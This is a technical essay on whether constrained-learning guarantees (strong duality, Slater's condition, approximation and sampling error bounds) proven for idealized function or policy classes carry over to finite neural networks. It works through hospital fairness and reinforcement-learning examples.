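# Safety guarantees that assume idealized function classes, and whether they hold for real neural networks

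## What do these guarantees promise, and what can break them?

Ordinary training looks for the machine-learning model with the smallest average error on a task. Constrained learning also requires the model to keep other measured quantities, such as harm or unfairness, below set limits. Roughly, a body of theorems guarantees that a fairly simple procedure, run on a finite sample, nearly respects the limits and gets close to the best performance they allow.

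The proofs assume that the learner can choose any function from inputs to outputs. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, they assume it can choose any policy. The argument for applying them to neural networks is that a large enough network can approximate almost any function. But a real network has a fixed size and learns from limited data through an imperfect training run, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how much of it still holds under those three conditions.

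Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that flags a disease in chest scans with as few errors as possible across all patients. Earlier tools did badly on a minority group that makes up 4% of patients, so the hospital also requires that the error rate on that group not exceed 8%.

### The constrained problem and its dual

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, write such problems in the following form, give or take notation:

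P* = min over f in F of E₀[ℓ₀(f(x), y)], subject to Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Here x is a scan and y is the correct diagnosis. The function class F is the set of functions the learner can choose from. It might contain every classifier that one network architecture can express or, in the ideal case, every function. The loss ℓ₀ measures mistakes, and E₀ averages it over all patients. The hospital has one constraint, so m = 1. E₁ averages over the minority group only, and c₁ is 0.08. Each average covers its whole group, including future patients, so nobody can compute it exactly.

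A classifier is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and in these guarantees "safe" means only "feasible". A feasible classifier can still cause harm that no constraint covers.

Finding a feasible network directly is awkward. Gradient descent, the standard training method, pushes one number downhill, and Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, note that there is typically no straightforward way to project a model back onto the set of, for example, fair classifiers. The usual way round this is to fold the constraints into the number. The Lagrangian does so:

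L(f, λ) = E₀[ℓ₀] + λ₁(E₁[ℓ₁] − c₁) + … + λₘ(Eₘ[ℓₘ] − cₘ)

Each weight λᵢ ≥ 0 is a multiplier, and it acts as a price on violating constraint i.

For fixed multipliers λ, g(λ) is the smallest value that L takes over the class. For a feasible classifier, every bracket is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is no larger than its plain loss, and g(λ) cannot exceed P*. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that maximize this lower bound. Its optimal value is D*, and P* − D* is the duality gap. When the gap is zero, strong duality holds, and the dual problem, which involves only unconstrained training, gives the exact optimal value of the constrained problem.

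A class with just two members can have a duality gap. Suppose classifier A errs on 6% of all patients and 12% of the group, and classifier B on 10% and 7%. Only B meets the 8% limit on group error, so P* is 10%. In percentage points, the Lagrangian is 6 + 4λ for A and 10 − λ for B. The smaller of the two is highest where the lines cross, at λ = 0.8. Both equal 9.2 there, so the duality gap is 10 − 9.2 = 0.8 points. The gap would vanish if the hospital could choose a classifier at random for each patient, using A one time in five, because the group error would then be exactly 8% and the overall error 9.2%. Very rich classes already contain something like these blends, which is the intuition behind strong duality for unlimited classes. The multiplier λ = 0.8 is also the rate at which the best blend's overall error falls as the limit is loosened, so raising the limit from 8% to 9% lowers that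 error from 9.2% to 8.4%.

Most of the theorems also need Slater's condition, which requires some member of the class to satisfy every constraint with a margin. B does so with a margin ξ of one point. Chamon and colleagues show that the sum of the multipliers is at most the largest possible loss divided by ξ, so the margin keeps them finite. A requirement that the class can only just meet may therefore have a very large multiplier.

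### The universal approximation theorem

The usual bridge from the ideal class to networks is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one bank of simple units between input and output. Let σ be any continuous sigmoidal function, that is, one that tends to 1 as its argument goes to +∞ and to 0 as it goes to −∞. The network computes

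G(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), j = 1, …, K

where K is the number of hidden units and the a, w and b are adjustable weights. Cybenko's theorem is this: for every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]^d and every ε > 0, there are a K and a set of weights for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. Nothing bounds K or the size of the weights.

The proof is by contradiction and does not construct a network. If networks could not get close to every continuous function, then by two standard results of functional analysis there would be a nonzero signed measure on the cube against which every hidden unit integrates to zero. As a unit is made steeper, it approaches a step function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the measure would have to assign zero to every half-space. Cybenko shows that the Fourier transform of such a measure is zero everywhere, so the measure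 itself is zero, which contradicts the assumption.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a broader version. Their σ can be discontinuous, as long as it never decreases and runs from 0 to 1. Networks with such a σ can still uniformly approximate any continuous function on any compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. The result also covers all Borel measurable functions, which include discontinuous ones and virtually any function an application could need. The approximation is weaker for these functions. Given any probability distribution over inputs and any ε > 0, some network is within ε of the target except on inputs whose total probability is below ε. Hornik (1991) later showed that any continuous, bounded and nonconstant σ is enough for continuous targets.

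The exception for improbable inputs matters to the hospital because, with ε at 5%, a network can be wrong about every patient in the 4% group and still count as a good approximation. Cybenko saw this problem in his own result on classification, which makes the set of misclassified points arbitrarily small but "does not guarantee their location". In principle, the hospital can ask for ε = 0.04%, which limits the failures to at most 1% of the group. A suitable network exists for that as well, but it may have to be far larger.

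The theorem leaves open how much larger the network must be, among other things. According to *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), approximation theorems "provide no efficiency, training, nor generalization guarantees". Cybenko suspected "quite strongly" that the overwhelming majority of problems would need astronomical numbers of units, because approximation tends to get drastically harder as the number of input variables grows. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) identified a large exception. If the target's Fourier transform has a bounded first moment (loosely, if the function does not wiggle too much at fine scales), the squared error, averaged over the inputs, falls in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of hidden units. Chamon and colleagues impose no such condition on the ideal solution of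 a constrained problem, so Barron's rate may or may not apply to it.

Proving that suitable weights exist also does not show how to find them. Hornik and colleagues wrote that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not fully determine. Inadequate learning covers most of what can go wrong in a training run, and the theorem does not address it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that "a universal approximation theorem is not a training theorem." The third cause also applies to the hospital, because some scans are ambiguous and this ambiguity sets a minimum error that no network of any size can beat. If that minimum is above 8% for the minority group, the problem has no feasible solution.

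*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) proves that good small networks can exist for a function even though no algorithm working from samples reaches the accuracy that their existence suggests. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives sharper limits for functions that a ReLU network (a common modern type) with n nonzero weights can match to within n^(−α). If error is measured at the worst input, no method using N samples can guarantee a rate better than about N^(−1/d) across the whole family, where d is the number of input variables, however large α is. One might have expected N^(−α), since determining n weights should take about n samples. With d = 10, halving the error at the N^(−1/d) rate takes about a thousand times as much data. Measuring root-mean-square error instead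 allows a better rate, but in high dimensions the limit is still about N^(−1/2), the familiar rate of random sampling. A particular function may be much easier to learn than these worst cases, but a guarantee for the whole family has to cover the hardest functions too.

The theorem also applies only on the cube, so a network that closely approximates f there may do anything outside it. An unchanged classifier can receive inputs from outside the cube when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images are unlike the old ones.

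### Three sources of error

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, divides these shortfalls into three errors, which add up to the gap between the best function of all and the one the training algorithm returns. Approximation error is the gap between the best function of all and the best function in the chosen class. Estimation error is the gap between the best function in the class and the member with the smallest average loss on the training examples. Optimization error is the gap between that member and the function the algorithm returns.

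Constrained learning has its own symbols for them. The approximation error ν measures how far the best available network can be from the ideal function. Chamon and colleagues require that every function in the ideal class have a network within ν of it on average, and they take that average under each distribution in the problem, so closeness over all patients is not enough if the network strays on the minority group. If the loss changes at most M times as fast as the classifier's output, a distance of ν costs at most Mν in loss. (An error rate does not behave so smoothly, since a tiny change of output can flip a diagnosis. In practice training uses a smooth substitute.)

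The estimation error ζ is a bound on the difference between a loss or constraint measured on a sample and its expected value. The bound must hold for all networks in the class at once, with high probability. The optimization error ρ is how far the trained network's objective is above the lowest value any network in the class reaches.

On a fixed budget, reducing one of these errors can increase another. A larger class lowers ν but raises ζ. More data lowers ζ, and more computation lowers ρ, but each extra example adds computation to every full pass over the data.

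To illustrate how the errors might add up, suppose the hospital has 10,000 labelled scans, 400 of them from the minority group.

| Classifier | Error, all patients | Error, minority group | Error that enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal function | 5.0% | 8.0% | none |
| Closest network | 5.3% | 8.4% | approximation (ν) |
| Best network on the training sample | 5.6% | 9.9% | estimation (ζ) |
| Network that training returns | 5.8% | 10.2% | optimization (ρ) |

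The sampling step hurts the group most. Standard bounds on ζ shrink like one over the square root of the number of examples, which is 0.01 for 10,000 scans and 0.05 for 400, a factor of five. Chamon and colleagues warn that when a constraint concerns a minority, few samples bear on it, so it may not be possible to impose the constraint at all.

### Why constraints change the stakes

In an ordinary learning problem, only the column for all patients would matter, and the hospital might well accept an error of 5.8% instead of 5.0%. But the hospital also promised an error of at most 8% for the group, and the group column shows 10.2%. Over 10,000 future scans from the group, that is about 220 more wrong results than the promise allows. Chamon and Ribeiro argue that feasibility, which means meeting the requirements, often takes priority over performance, because a very accurate "fair" classifier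 serves no fair purpose if it misses the fairness requirement.

Chamon and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and required the predicted reoffending rate in each racial group to be at most 1% above the overall predicted rate. Without the constraint, the model predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-Americans and 38.4% of people overall. With it, the predicted rate for African-Americans on test data was 1.5% above the overall rate, which is a large improvement but still violates the 1% limit.

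A good total score does not show that a model is safe, either. Engineers often add a penalty for violations, with a fixed weight, to the loss and train on the sum. Classical learning theory then guarantees that the sum on new data will be close to the sum on the training data, but Chamon and Ribeiro point out that this guarantee does not cover the separate requirements. Suppose the overall error is 5% and the group error is 8% in training, but they are 3% and 10% on new data. With equal weights, the total is 13% both times, even though the group error now exceeds its limit.

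A theory of constrained learning therefore needs a success criterion that covers both the constraints and the loss. Chamon and colleagues call a class near-PACC learnable (nearly probably approximately correct constrained) if some algorithm, given enough samples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a model that exceeds no limit by more than ε and whose loss is within ε₀ + ε of the optimum P*. With enough data, ε and δ can be made arbitrarily small, but ε₀ is fixed because it comes from the approximation error. This definition allows a network's limited richness to worsen the loss but not to loosen the constraints, which is a demanding requirement for any training method.

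Even then the constraint holds only up to ε. The obvious precaution is to train against a stricter limit. To absorb the 2.2-point shortfall in the table, the hospital would have to aim for 5.8% on the group, which works only if some network in the class can reach 5.8%. The margin in Slater's condition is in effect how far the limit can be tightened while some network in the class can still meet it.

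Constraints also make the three errors harder to separate. In unconstrained learning, one can calculate approximation error separately and add it to the others. Under constraints, a network's limits also affect which models are feasible, and the resulting error depends on how demanding the requirements are, so Chamon and colleagues conclude that approximation error is no longer a separate source of error. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) makes a similar argument about optimization error, which earlier theory had largely set aside but which can be crucial in constrained learning. In the paper's fairness experiment, after accuracy had settled, the model violated at least one constraint at 85% of the training iterations shown.

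### From the ideal class to a deployed model

The argument for extending the guarantee to a real network starts with the ideal class, where strong duality makes the dual problem exact. It then replaces the ideal class with a finite network, which should change the dual problem's value only slightly if ν is small. Next, it replaces true expectations with sample averages, which introduces ζ. Chamon and colleagues stress that this order is crucial. Sampling first would require learning an unlimited class from finite data, which is much harder than learning a network. Starting from the network would lose strong duality, because the problem would no longer be convex. The last step replaces exact minimization with a training run, with error ρ. For the hospital's promise to hold, that run must come close to the best value of the Lagrangian, and the particular network it produces must also be feasible.

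## Why does an unlimited function class make the guarantee work?

In the hospital example, choosing at random between two classifiers for each patient closed the duality gap. An unlimited function class can close the gap without randomness, as we can see with a simpler pair of models.

Model A has loss 0 and risk 1, model B has loss 1 and risk 0, and the limit on risk is 0.5. Only B is feasible, so the primal optimum P* is 1. The Lagrangian is 0.5λ for A and 1 − 0.5λ for B. The smaller of the two is largest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5. The dual optimum D* is therefore 0.5, which leaves a duality gap of 0.5. The gap exists even though Slater's condition holds, as B meets the limit with a margin of 0.5. The minimizer is A when λ is below 1 and B when λ is above 1, and the two tie at λ = 1. No multiplier yields a model with a risk of exactly 0.5, because the class does not contain one.

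Now suppose the learner can splice the two models, using A on some inputs and B on the others, and that loss and risk lie between 0 and 1 on every input. Then A must have risk 1 everywhere and B must have loss 1 everywhere, so a splice that uses A on half of the inputs has loss 0.5 and risk 0.5. This splice is feasible, so P* falls to 0.5. D* does not change, because the Lagrangian of a splice is a weighted average of A's and B's and so cannot be lower than both. The fall in P* therefore closes the gap.

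This requires inputs that can be split in half. With only one possible input, the gap stays at 0.5. With three equally likely inputs, the splice can use A on at most one, which gives a loss of 2/3 and a gap of 1/6. In general, with N equally likely inputs, the gap is zero if N is even and 1/(2N) if N is odd, so it soon becomes negligible as N grows.

### Supervised learning

Chamon and colleagues prove the general version for classification, with any finite number of constraints and possibly non-convex losses. Besides Slater's condition, they require the data to be non-atomic, meaning that no single input has positive probability among the inputs with any given label. They also require the class to be decomposable, meaning that if you use one member on any measurable set of inputs and another member everywhere else, the resulting function is also in the class.

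The proof concerns the set C of attainable results. A point (s₀, s₁, …, sₘ) belongs to C if some function in the class has an expected loss of at most s₀ and expected constraint losses of at most s₁, …, sₘ. For the two-model class, C consists of every point at least as large in both coordinates as (0, 1) or (1, 0), which leaves out points between them such as (0.5, 0.5). Splices add the missing points on or above the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which makes C convex.

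To show that C is convex in general, take two functions f and g from the class and a number t between 0 and 1. For any set Z of inputs, list what Z contributes to each expected loss of f and of g, separately for each label. The hospital's problem has two functions, two losses and two diagnoses, so its list has eight numbers. These are all zero for the empty set and equal the full expected losses for the set of all inputs. If the data are non-atomic, the lists for all possible sets Z form a convex set by Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a result from measure theory. Some set T therefore contributes exactly the fraction t of each of the eight full expected losses, and the remaining inputs contribute the fraction 1 − t.

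The new function equals f on T and g everywhere else. Each of its expected losses equals t times the corresponding expected loss of f plus (1 − t) times that of g. The class is decomposable, so it contains this function, and C is therefore convex.

Lyapunov's theorem is needed because one set of scans has to divide every loss of both functions in the same proportion. If there were only a single number to divide, it would be enough to sort the scans by, say, brightness and move a cut-off until the scans below it contributed the right fraction.

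Strong duality then follows from geometry:

1. The point (P*, c₁, …, cₘ) lies on the edge of C. If it were inside, some function would meet all the limits with a loss below P*.
2. Through any point on the edge of a convex set one can draw a flat surface that has the whole set on one side. So there are weights μ₀, …, μₘ, not all zero, for which μ₀s₀ + μ₁s₁ + … + μₘsₘ ≥ μ₀P* + μ₁c₁ + … + μₘcₘ at every point of C.
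3. No weight is negative, because C extends without end towards larger values, and a negative weight would eventually break the inequality.
4. The weight μ₀ is not zero. If it were, the inequality would fail for the function in Slater's condition, which is below every limit.
5. Dividing by μ₀ gives L(f, λ) ≥ P* for every f in the class, with λᵢ = μᵢ/μ₀. Hence D* ≥ P*. Since D* can never exceed P*, the two are equal.

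The second step fails for the two-model class. With loss on the horizontal axis, the point is (1, 0.5). A vertical line through it has A on the wrong side, and any downward-sloping line through it has B on the wrong side.

Slater's condition thus supplies finite multipliers, while non-atomic data and decomposability supply the convexity. A small class lacks decomposability, so the two-model class can have a gap of 0.5 even when the data is non-atomic. A network architecture of fixed size has the same problem in a milder form. To reproduce a splice, one network would have to compute f, g and whether the input is in T. Lyapunov's theorem proves only that T exists, and T may be too complicated for the architecture to represent. The resulting loss depends on how closely some network of that architecture can approximate the splice.

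The proof doesn't rely on convex losses because a splice outputs either f's answer or g's on each input, never a mixture of the two. If all the losses are convex, as cross-entropy is, a simpler proof works. The loss of an averaged output is then no higher than the average of the two losses, so the class only needs to contain averages of its members, and the proof holds even if the data distribution has atoms. But error rates and rates of positive predictions are not convex, so fairness constraints usually need the proof with splicing.

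Chamon and colleagues' ideal class is the closed convex hull of the networks, meaning all weighted averages of networks with the given architecture and all limits of such averages. The limits are necessary because continuous functions alone are not decomposable: a splice can jump at the border of T. A sequence of increasingly steep continuous functions can approximate that jump as closely as one likes, on average over the inputs.

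Practical problems do not always fit these conditions. A digital scan has finitely many possible pixel values, so every scan is technically an atom, though its probability is tiny. Short records are a bigger problem because many people will share the same one if it holds only an age band, a sex and a number of earlier offences. Model classes can also fail to meet the conditions. Chamon and colleagues trained a logistic model on COMPAS with limits on the rate of positive predictions. Those limits are not convex, and averages of logistic curves cannot reproduce every splice, so neither version of the theorem covers the experiment.

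When the label is a continuous quantity, such as blood pressure, the list of contributions has infinitely many entries, one set for each possible label, and Lyapunov's theorem can fail for infinite lists. Chamon and colleagues therefore also assume that the losses vary smoothly with the label, and they divide the range of labels into ever finer intervals. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) avoids this assumption by summing over the labels first, which leaves a list of 2(m + 1) numbers however many labels there are. The paper requires the joint distribution of inputs and labels to be non-atomic, but its proof divides only the inputs, so the distribution of the inputs alone must be non-atomic.

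### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent passes through a sequence of states, takes an action in each and collects rewards. A stochastic policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Its value for the i-th reward is

Vᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The goal is to maximize V₀ while keeping V₁, …, Vₘ at or above set limits. Because this is a maximization, the dual value D* is now an upper bound on P*.

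*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if the learner can choose any stochastic policy, the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. The proof cannot splice two policies together state by state, because an agent's actions affect which states it reaches later.

Suppose a robot must pass two doors to reach its goal, and turning back at either door ends the task. The first door leads through a busy workshop, so the robot may use it at most half of the time. One policy always goes through both doors, and another always turns back. Averaging their action probabilities gives a 50% chance of going through each door, so the robot reaches its goal only 25% of the time. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the two policies would achieve 50%. A single policy could also achieve 50% by going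 through the first door half of the time and always going through the second.

One obtains that policy by averaging visits instead of action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy is

q(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

or, in words, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. At the second door, all the visits come from the policy that always goes on, so the combined policy always goes on there too.

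The occupancy measure is useful because every value is linear in it: (1 − γ)Vᵢ is the sum (or integral) of rᵢ(s, a) q(s, a) over all states and actions. The remaining question is whether the average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. Paternain and colleagues take this from an earlier theorem. For finitely many states and actions, the reason is short. Every occupancy measure satisfies, for each state s′,

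Σₐ q(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ p(s′|s, a) q(s, a)

where p₀ is the distribution of the starting state and p(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The left side is the share of time in s′, and the right side counts starts in s′ and arrivals from elsewhere. Conversely, any non-negative q that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of the policy π(a|s) = q(s, a) / Σₐ′ q(s, a′). (In states that the agent never visits, any action will do.) The equations are linear, so a weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The set of occupancy measures over all stochastic policies is therefore convex.

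Let P(e) be the best achievable V₀ after raising the limits by e = (e₁, …, eₘ). Take two choices of e and the best policy for each, and form a weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures. Some policy has that averaged measure, and each of its values is the same weighted average of the two policies' values. It therefore meets the averaged limits, so P at the averaged e is at least the same weighted average of the two optimal values. This means P is concave, and the Fenchel–Moreau theorem then gives a zero duality gap under Slater's condition.

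The proof does not require non-atomic data, because the policy's own randomness provides the mixing. It does require that the action probabilities can be set freely and separately in every state, since dividing q(s, a) by its sum can produce any policy. The transition probabilities p must also be the same under both policies.

Deterministic policies can leave a gap because they don't randomize. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, where one action has loss 0 and risk 1 at every step and the other has loss 1 and risk 0. If the policy sees only the state, there are two deterministic policies, and they reproduce the two-model example with its gap of 0.5. Choosing between the actions at random in each step closes the gap. But in continuous spaces, randomness can be unnecessary. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that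 the values deterministic policies can attain in such problems form a convex set, which gives a zero gap under a Slater condition. A continuous state can replace the randomness because the policy can take one action in some states and the other action in states right next to them.

A small class of stochastic policies can also have a gap. Suppose the robot's sensors cannot tell the two doors apart, so its policy is a single number u, the chance of going on at either door. Ignoring discounting, the robot reaches its goal with probability u², and the limit requires u ≤ 0.5, so P* = 0.25. The Lagrangian is u² + λ(0.5 − u). It is convex in u, so its maximum is at u = 0 or u = 1 and is the larger of 0.5λ and 1 − 0.5λ. This is smallest at λ = 1, so D* = 0.5. The class contains infinitely many stochastic policies but still has a gap of 0.25, because every policy in it must use the same probability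 at both doors.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Even with every stochastic policy available, the gap can reappear if the learner does not know the exact transition probabilities and wants the limits to hold in the worst case. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the probabilities may be anything in an uncertainty set, and each of a policy's values is the lowest it could have under any model in the set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states and two actions.

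One can picture it as a machine that is either working or under inspection. While the machine is working, the operator can leave it alone or request an inspection. A request succeeds with a probability that can be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and an inspection lasts one step before the machine returns to work. The reward V₀ counts time at work and the constraint value V₁ counts time under inspection, both with a discount factor γ of 0.5. The operator wants to maximize V₀ while keeping V₁ at or above a set minimum.

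If the success probability were known, V₀ and V₁ would add up to 2, because the machine is in exactly one of the states at each step. Every trade-off would lie on a straight line, and there would be no gap. But the worst case for work is a 75% success rate for requests, and the worst case for inspection is 25%. The robust problem uses one of these for the reward and the other for the constraint, even though they cannot both be true.

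Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a required inspection value of 1. That requirement is impossible to meet, since the worst-case inspection value is 2/9 even if the operator requests an inspection at every opportunity. Their formulas do give a gap for a requirement that is possible, such as 1/9:

| Chance of requesting an inspection | Worst-case work value | Worst-case inspection value |
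|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 8/17 | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The best feasible policy is the middle one, so P* = 1.7. The dual value is halfway between the first and last policies, at D* = 19/11, or about 1.727. The gap is about 0.027. This is far smaller than the printed figure but still positive, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not extend to robust problems.

The example also shows where their proof fails. To reproduce the half-and-half average of the first and last policies, the operator must request an inspection with probability 8/19 under the 75% model but 8/17 under the 25% model, so no single policy reproduces the average under both.

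*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) attributes the failure to the worst transition model, which can differ from policy to policy, so that the occupancy measures no longer form a convex set. The failure also occurs in the machine example, where the reward and the constraint each have the same worst model under every policy. There, it is enough that the reward's worst model differs from the constraint's.

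Uncertainty about the transition model is easier to handle without constraints. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the transition model as chosen by an adversary who wants to lower the agent's reward. If the uncertainty is separate for each state-action pair, the adversary can choose the worst transitions for each pair without adapting to the policy. The game then has the same value whoever moves first, and this form of strong duality holds even if the uncertainty set is not convex. The machine's uncertainty is also separate for each pair, but the constraint in effect adds a second adversary.

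Changing what counts as a policy can restore strong duality. If the operator tosses a coin once, at the start, to decide between always and never requesting inspections, the worst-case work value is 1.727 and the worst-case inspection value is 1/9, which closes the gap. Ma and colleagues discuss an earlier proof that relies on picking a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round, and they object that this redefines the problem. Their own algorithm uses no multipliers. When the current policy violates a limit by more than a tolerance, the algorithm improves the value that falls short, and otherwise it improves the reward. After T steps, the guarantee bounds the errors in both reward and constraints by a term of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. More training does not remove the second term.

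A positive gap removes the general reason to expect methods based on multipliers to succeed, but Ma and colleagues also point out that it does not prove they must fail. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to keep such methods, by tracking the gap or by restricting the policies to classes with strong duality, gave no explicit bounds on the number of iterations or samples.

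### Equality constraints

Some requirements fix a quantity instead of bounding it. For example, demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires a classifier to make positive predictions at the same rate in each group as in the whole population. The splicing argument applies unchanged to these equality constraints. A splice averages expected losses exactly, so if two functions satisfy an equality, a suitable splice of them does too. But equality constraints are a problem for Slater's condition, because no function can satisfy an equality by a margin.

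Rewriting the equality as an inequality does not make it possible to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. For example, minimizing x subject to x = 0 gives an optimal value of 0. The Lagrangian is x + λx, which is 0 for every x if λ = −1, so the dual problem has a solution. (The multiplier of an equality may be negative, since the loss might improve on either side of the target.) Writing the constraint as x² ≤ 0 changes the Lagrangian to x + λx², whose minimum is −1/(4λ) for λ > 0. This approaches 0 only as λ grows without bound, so no finite multiplier solves the dual problem.

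Another option is to accept any value within a tolerance ε of the target. This restores some room but changes the problem, and Barthakur and Chamon warn that a very small ε can make it ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors have large effects. They tried several tolerances on COMPAS with ten random data splits. The disparity between groups and the final multipliers were about the same with ε = 0.0001 as with exact equality, but the disparity was noticeably larger with ε = 0.01.

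Instead of Slater's condition, Barthakur and Chamon require that, for some ξ > 0, the function class can attain every combination of constraint values within a distance ξ of the targets, both in expectation and on the training sample. If all the constraints are inequalities, this reduces to requiring that a strictly feasible model exist. With equalities the requirement is stronger, and for finite networks the error bound also gains a term for how sensitive the outputs are to the weights.

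Demographic parity can violate the new condition when the groups do not overlap and together make up the whole population. The differences between the group rates and the overall rate, weighted by group size, then always add up to zero. No classifier can exceed the overall rate in every group at once, so some small deviations from parity are impossible for any function class, however rich. Dropping one group's constraint fixes this without changing the problem, because the remaining constraints already imply the dropped one.

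## How much survives when a finite network replaces the ideal class?

A network of fixed size cannot reproduce every splice of two classifiers or every stochastic policy, so there is usually a duality gap. The theorems for networks bound this gap by a multiple of ν, the distance from the ideal function to the nearest network. The multiplier can be large when the constraints are hard to meet or when an agent plans far ahead.

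### The bound for supervised learning

Chamon and colleagues compare two values. P_net is the lowest loss of any feasible network in the class, and D̂ is the optimal value of the dual problem when a sample stands in for the true averages. With high probability,

|P_net − D̂| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

As before, M is the most that a loss can change per unit of change in the output, and ζ is the sampling error. Δ is the largest sum of multipliers in any of the dual problems that the proof uses. It is at most B/ξ, where B is the largest possible loss and ξ is a margin. The theorem requires slightly more than Slater's condition, because some network must meet every limit with room Mν + ξ. Approximation error uses up Mν of that room, leaving ξ.

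Suppose M and B are both 1, ξ is 0.05 and ν is 0.01. Then Δ can be as large as 20, and the approximation term alone allows an error of 21 × 0.01 = 0.21 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. If the dual value is 0.10, the best feasible network could have a loss anywhere from 0.10 to 0.31, even with unlimited data. Halving ξ raises the term to 0.41. With ξ back at 0.05, ν would have to be below 0.0005 to bring the term down to 0.01.

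The multipliers appear because a network that approximates the ideal solution might slightly exceed the limits, so the proof has to leave a margin, which reduces performance. P_ideal is the optimum over the ideal class, and D_net is the network's dual value computed with the true averages.

1. Tighten every limit by Mν, and take the best function in the ideal class for the tightened problem. Call its loss P_tight.
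2. Some network is within ν of this function, so each of the network's losses is at most Mν higher. The network therefore meets the original limits, and P_net ≤ P_tight + Mν.
3. Let Λ be the sum of the optimal multipliers of the tightened problem. At these multipliers, the tightened Lagrangian exceeds the original one by exactly ΛMν, and the minimum of the original one cannot exceed P_ideal. Strong duality for the ideal class then gives P_tight ≤ P_ideal + ΛMν.
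4. Every network belongs to the ideal class, so minimizing the Lagrangian over networks cannot give a lower value than minimizing it over the whole class. Hence D_net ≥ P_ideal.

Since a dual value never exceeds the optimum it bounds, these steps combine into

P_ideal ≤ D_net ≤ P_net ≤ P_ideal + (1 + Λ)Mν

The same quantity therefore bounds both the network's duality gap and the performance lost by using a network. *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) had already proved the part about D_net for convex losses. It also explains that when the constraints barely change the solution, Λ is close to zero and the only error comes from approximating one function. When the constraints are hard to satisfy, the dual value is a poor guide unless the network is very rich. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which imposes constraints on individual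 inputs, gives the same kind of bound, with Mν weighted by the multipliers of a tightened problem.

Barthakur and Chamon point out that the second step does not work for equality constraints. A network that approximates a function meeting a target exactly will usually miss the target slightly, and there is no way to tighten an equality to compensate.

The figure of 0.21 is pessimistic because B/ξ is a crude limit on the multipliers, as the hospital's choice between classifiers A and B shows. Suppose networks can match every blend of A and B closely enough that Mν is 0.2 percentage points (treating the error rates as smooth losses). B's margin of one point then leaves ξ = 0.8 points, and B/ξ is 100/0.8 = 125. The bound therefore allows an error of 126 × 0.2 = 25.2 points, which is too large to be useful. But the actual multiplier is 0.8, so the error is at most 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 points.

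The proof that Δ ≤ B/ξ also gives a sharper limit. The sum of the multipliers is at most the loss of the model with the margin minus the loss of the best unconstrained model, all divided by ξ. Classifier B's overall error is 10% and A's is 6%, so the sum is at most 4/0.8 = 5, and the error is at most 1.2 points. The hospital could estimate this limit by training one model without the constraint and another with a stricter constraint.

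### The bound for reinforcement learning

An agent's errors can accumulate, because one different action can lead to different states for the rest of the run. Paternain and colleagues call a class of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy π_θ that satisfies, in every state s,

Σₐ |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| ≤ ε

For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral. The distance ranges from 0 to 2, and ε has the role that ν has in supervised learning. Their theorem states that

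P* ≥ D_net ≥ P* − (B₀ + ΛB_r) ε/(1 − γ)

P* is the best value that any stochastic policy can achieve within the constraints. B₀ is the largest size of the main reward at any step, and B_r is the largest size of the rewards in the constraints. Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers when every limit is raised by B_r ε/(1 − γ). Paternain and colleagues conclude that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a parametrized policy.

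Their proof first bounds x, the total difference between the occupancy measures of π and π_θ. Differences in action probabilities add at most ε to x, and differences in where the agent was one step earlier carry over with weight γ. So x ≤ ε + γx, which gives x ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

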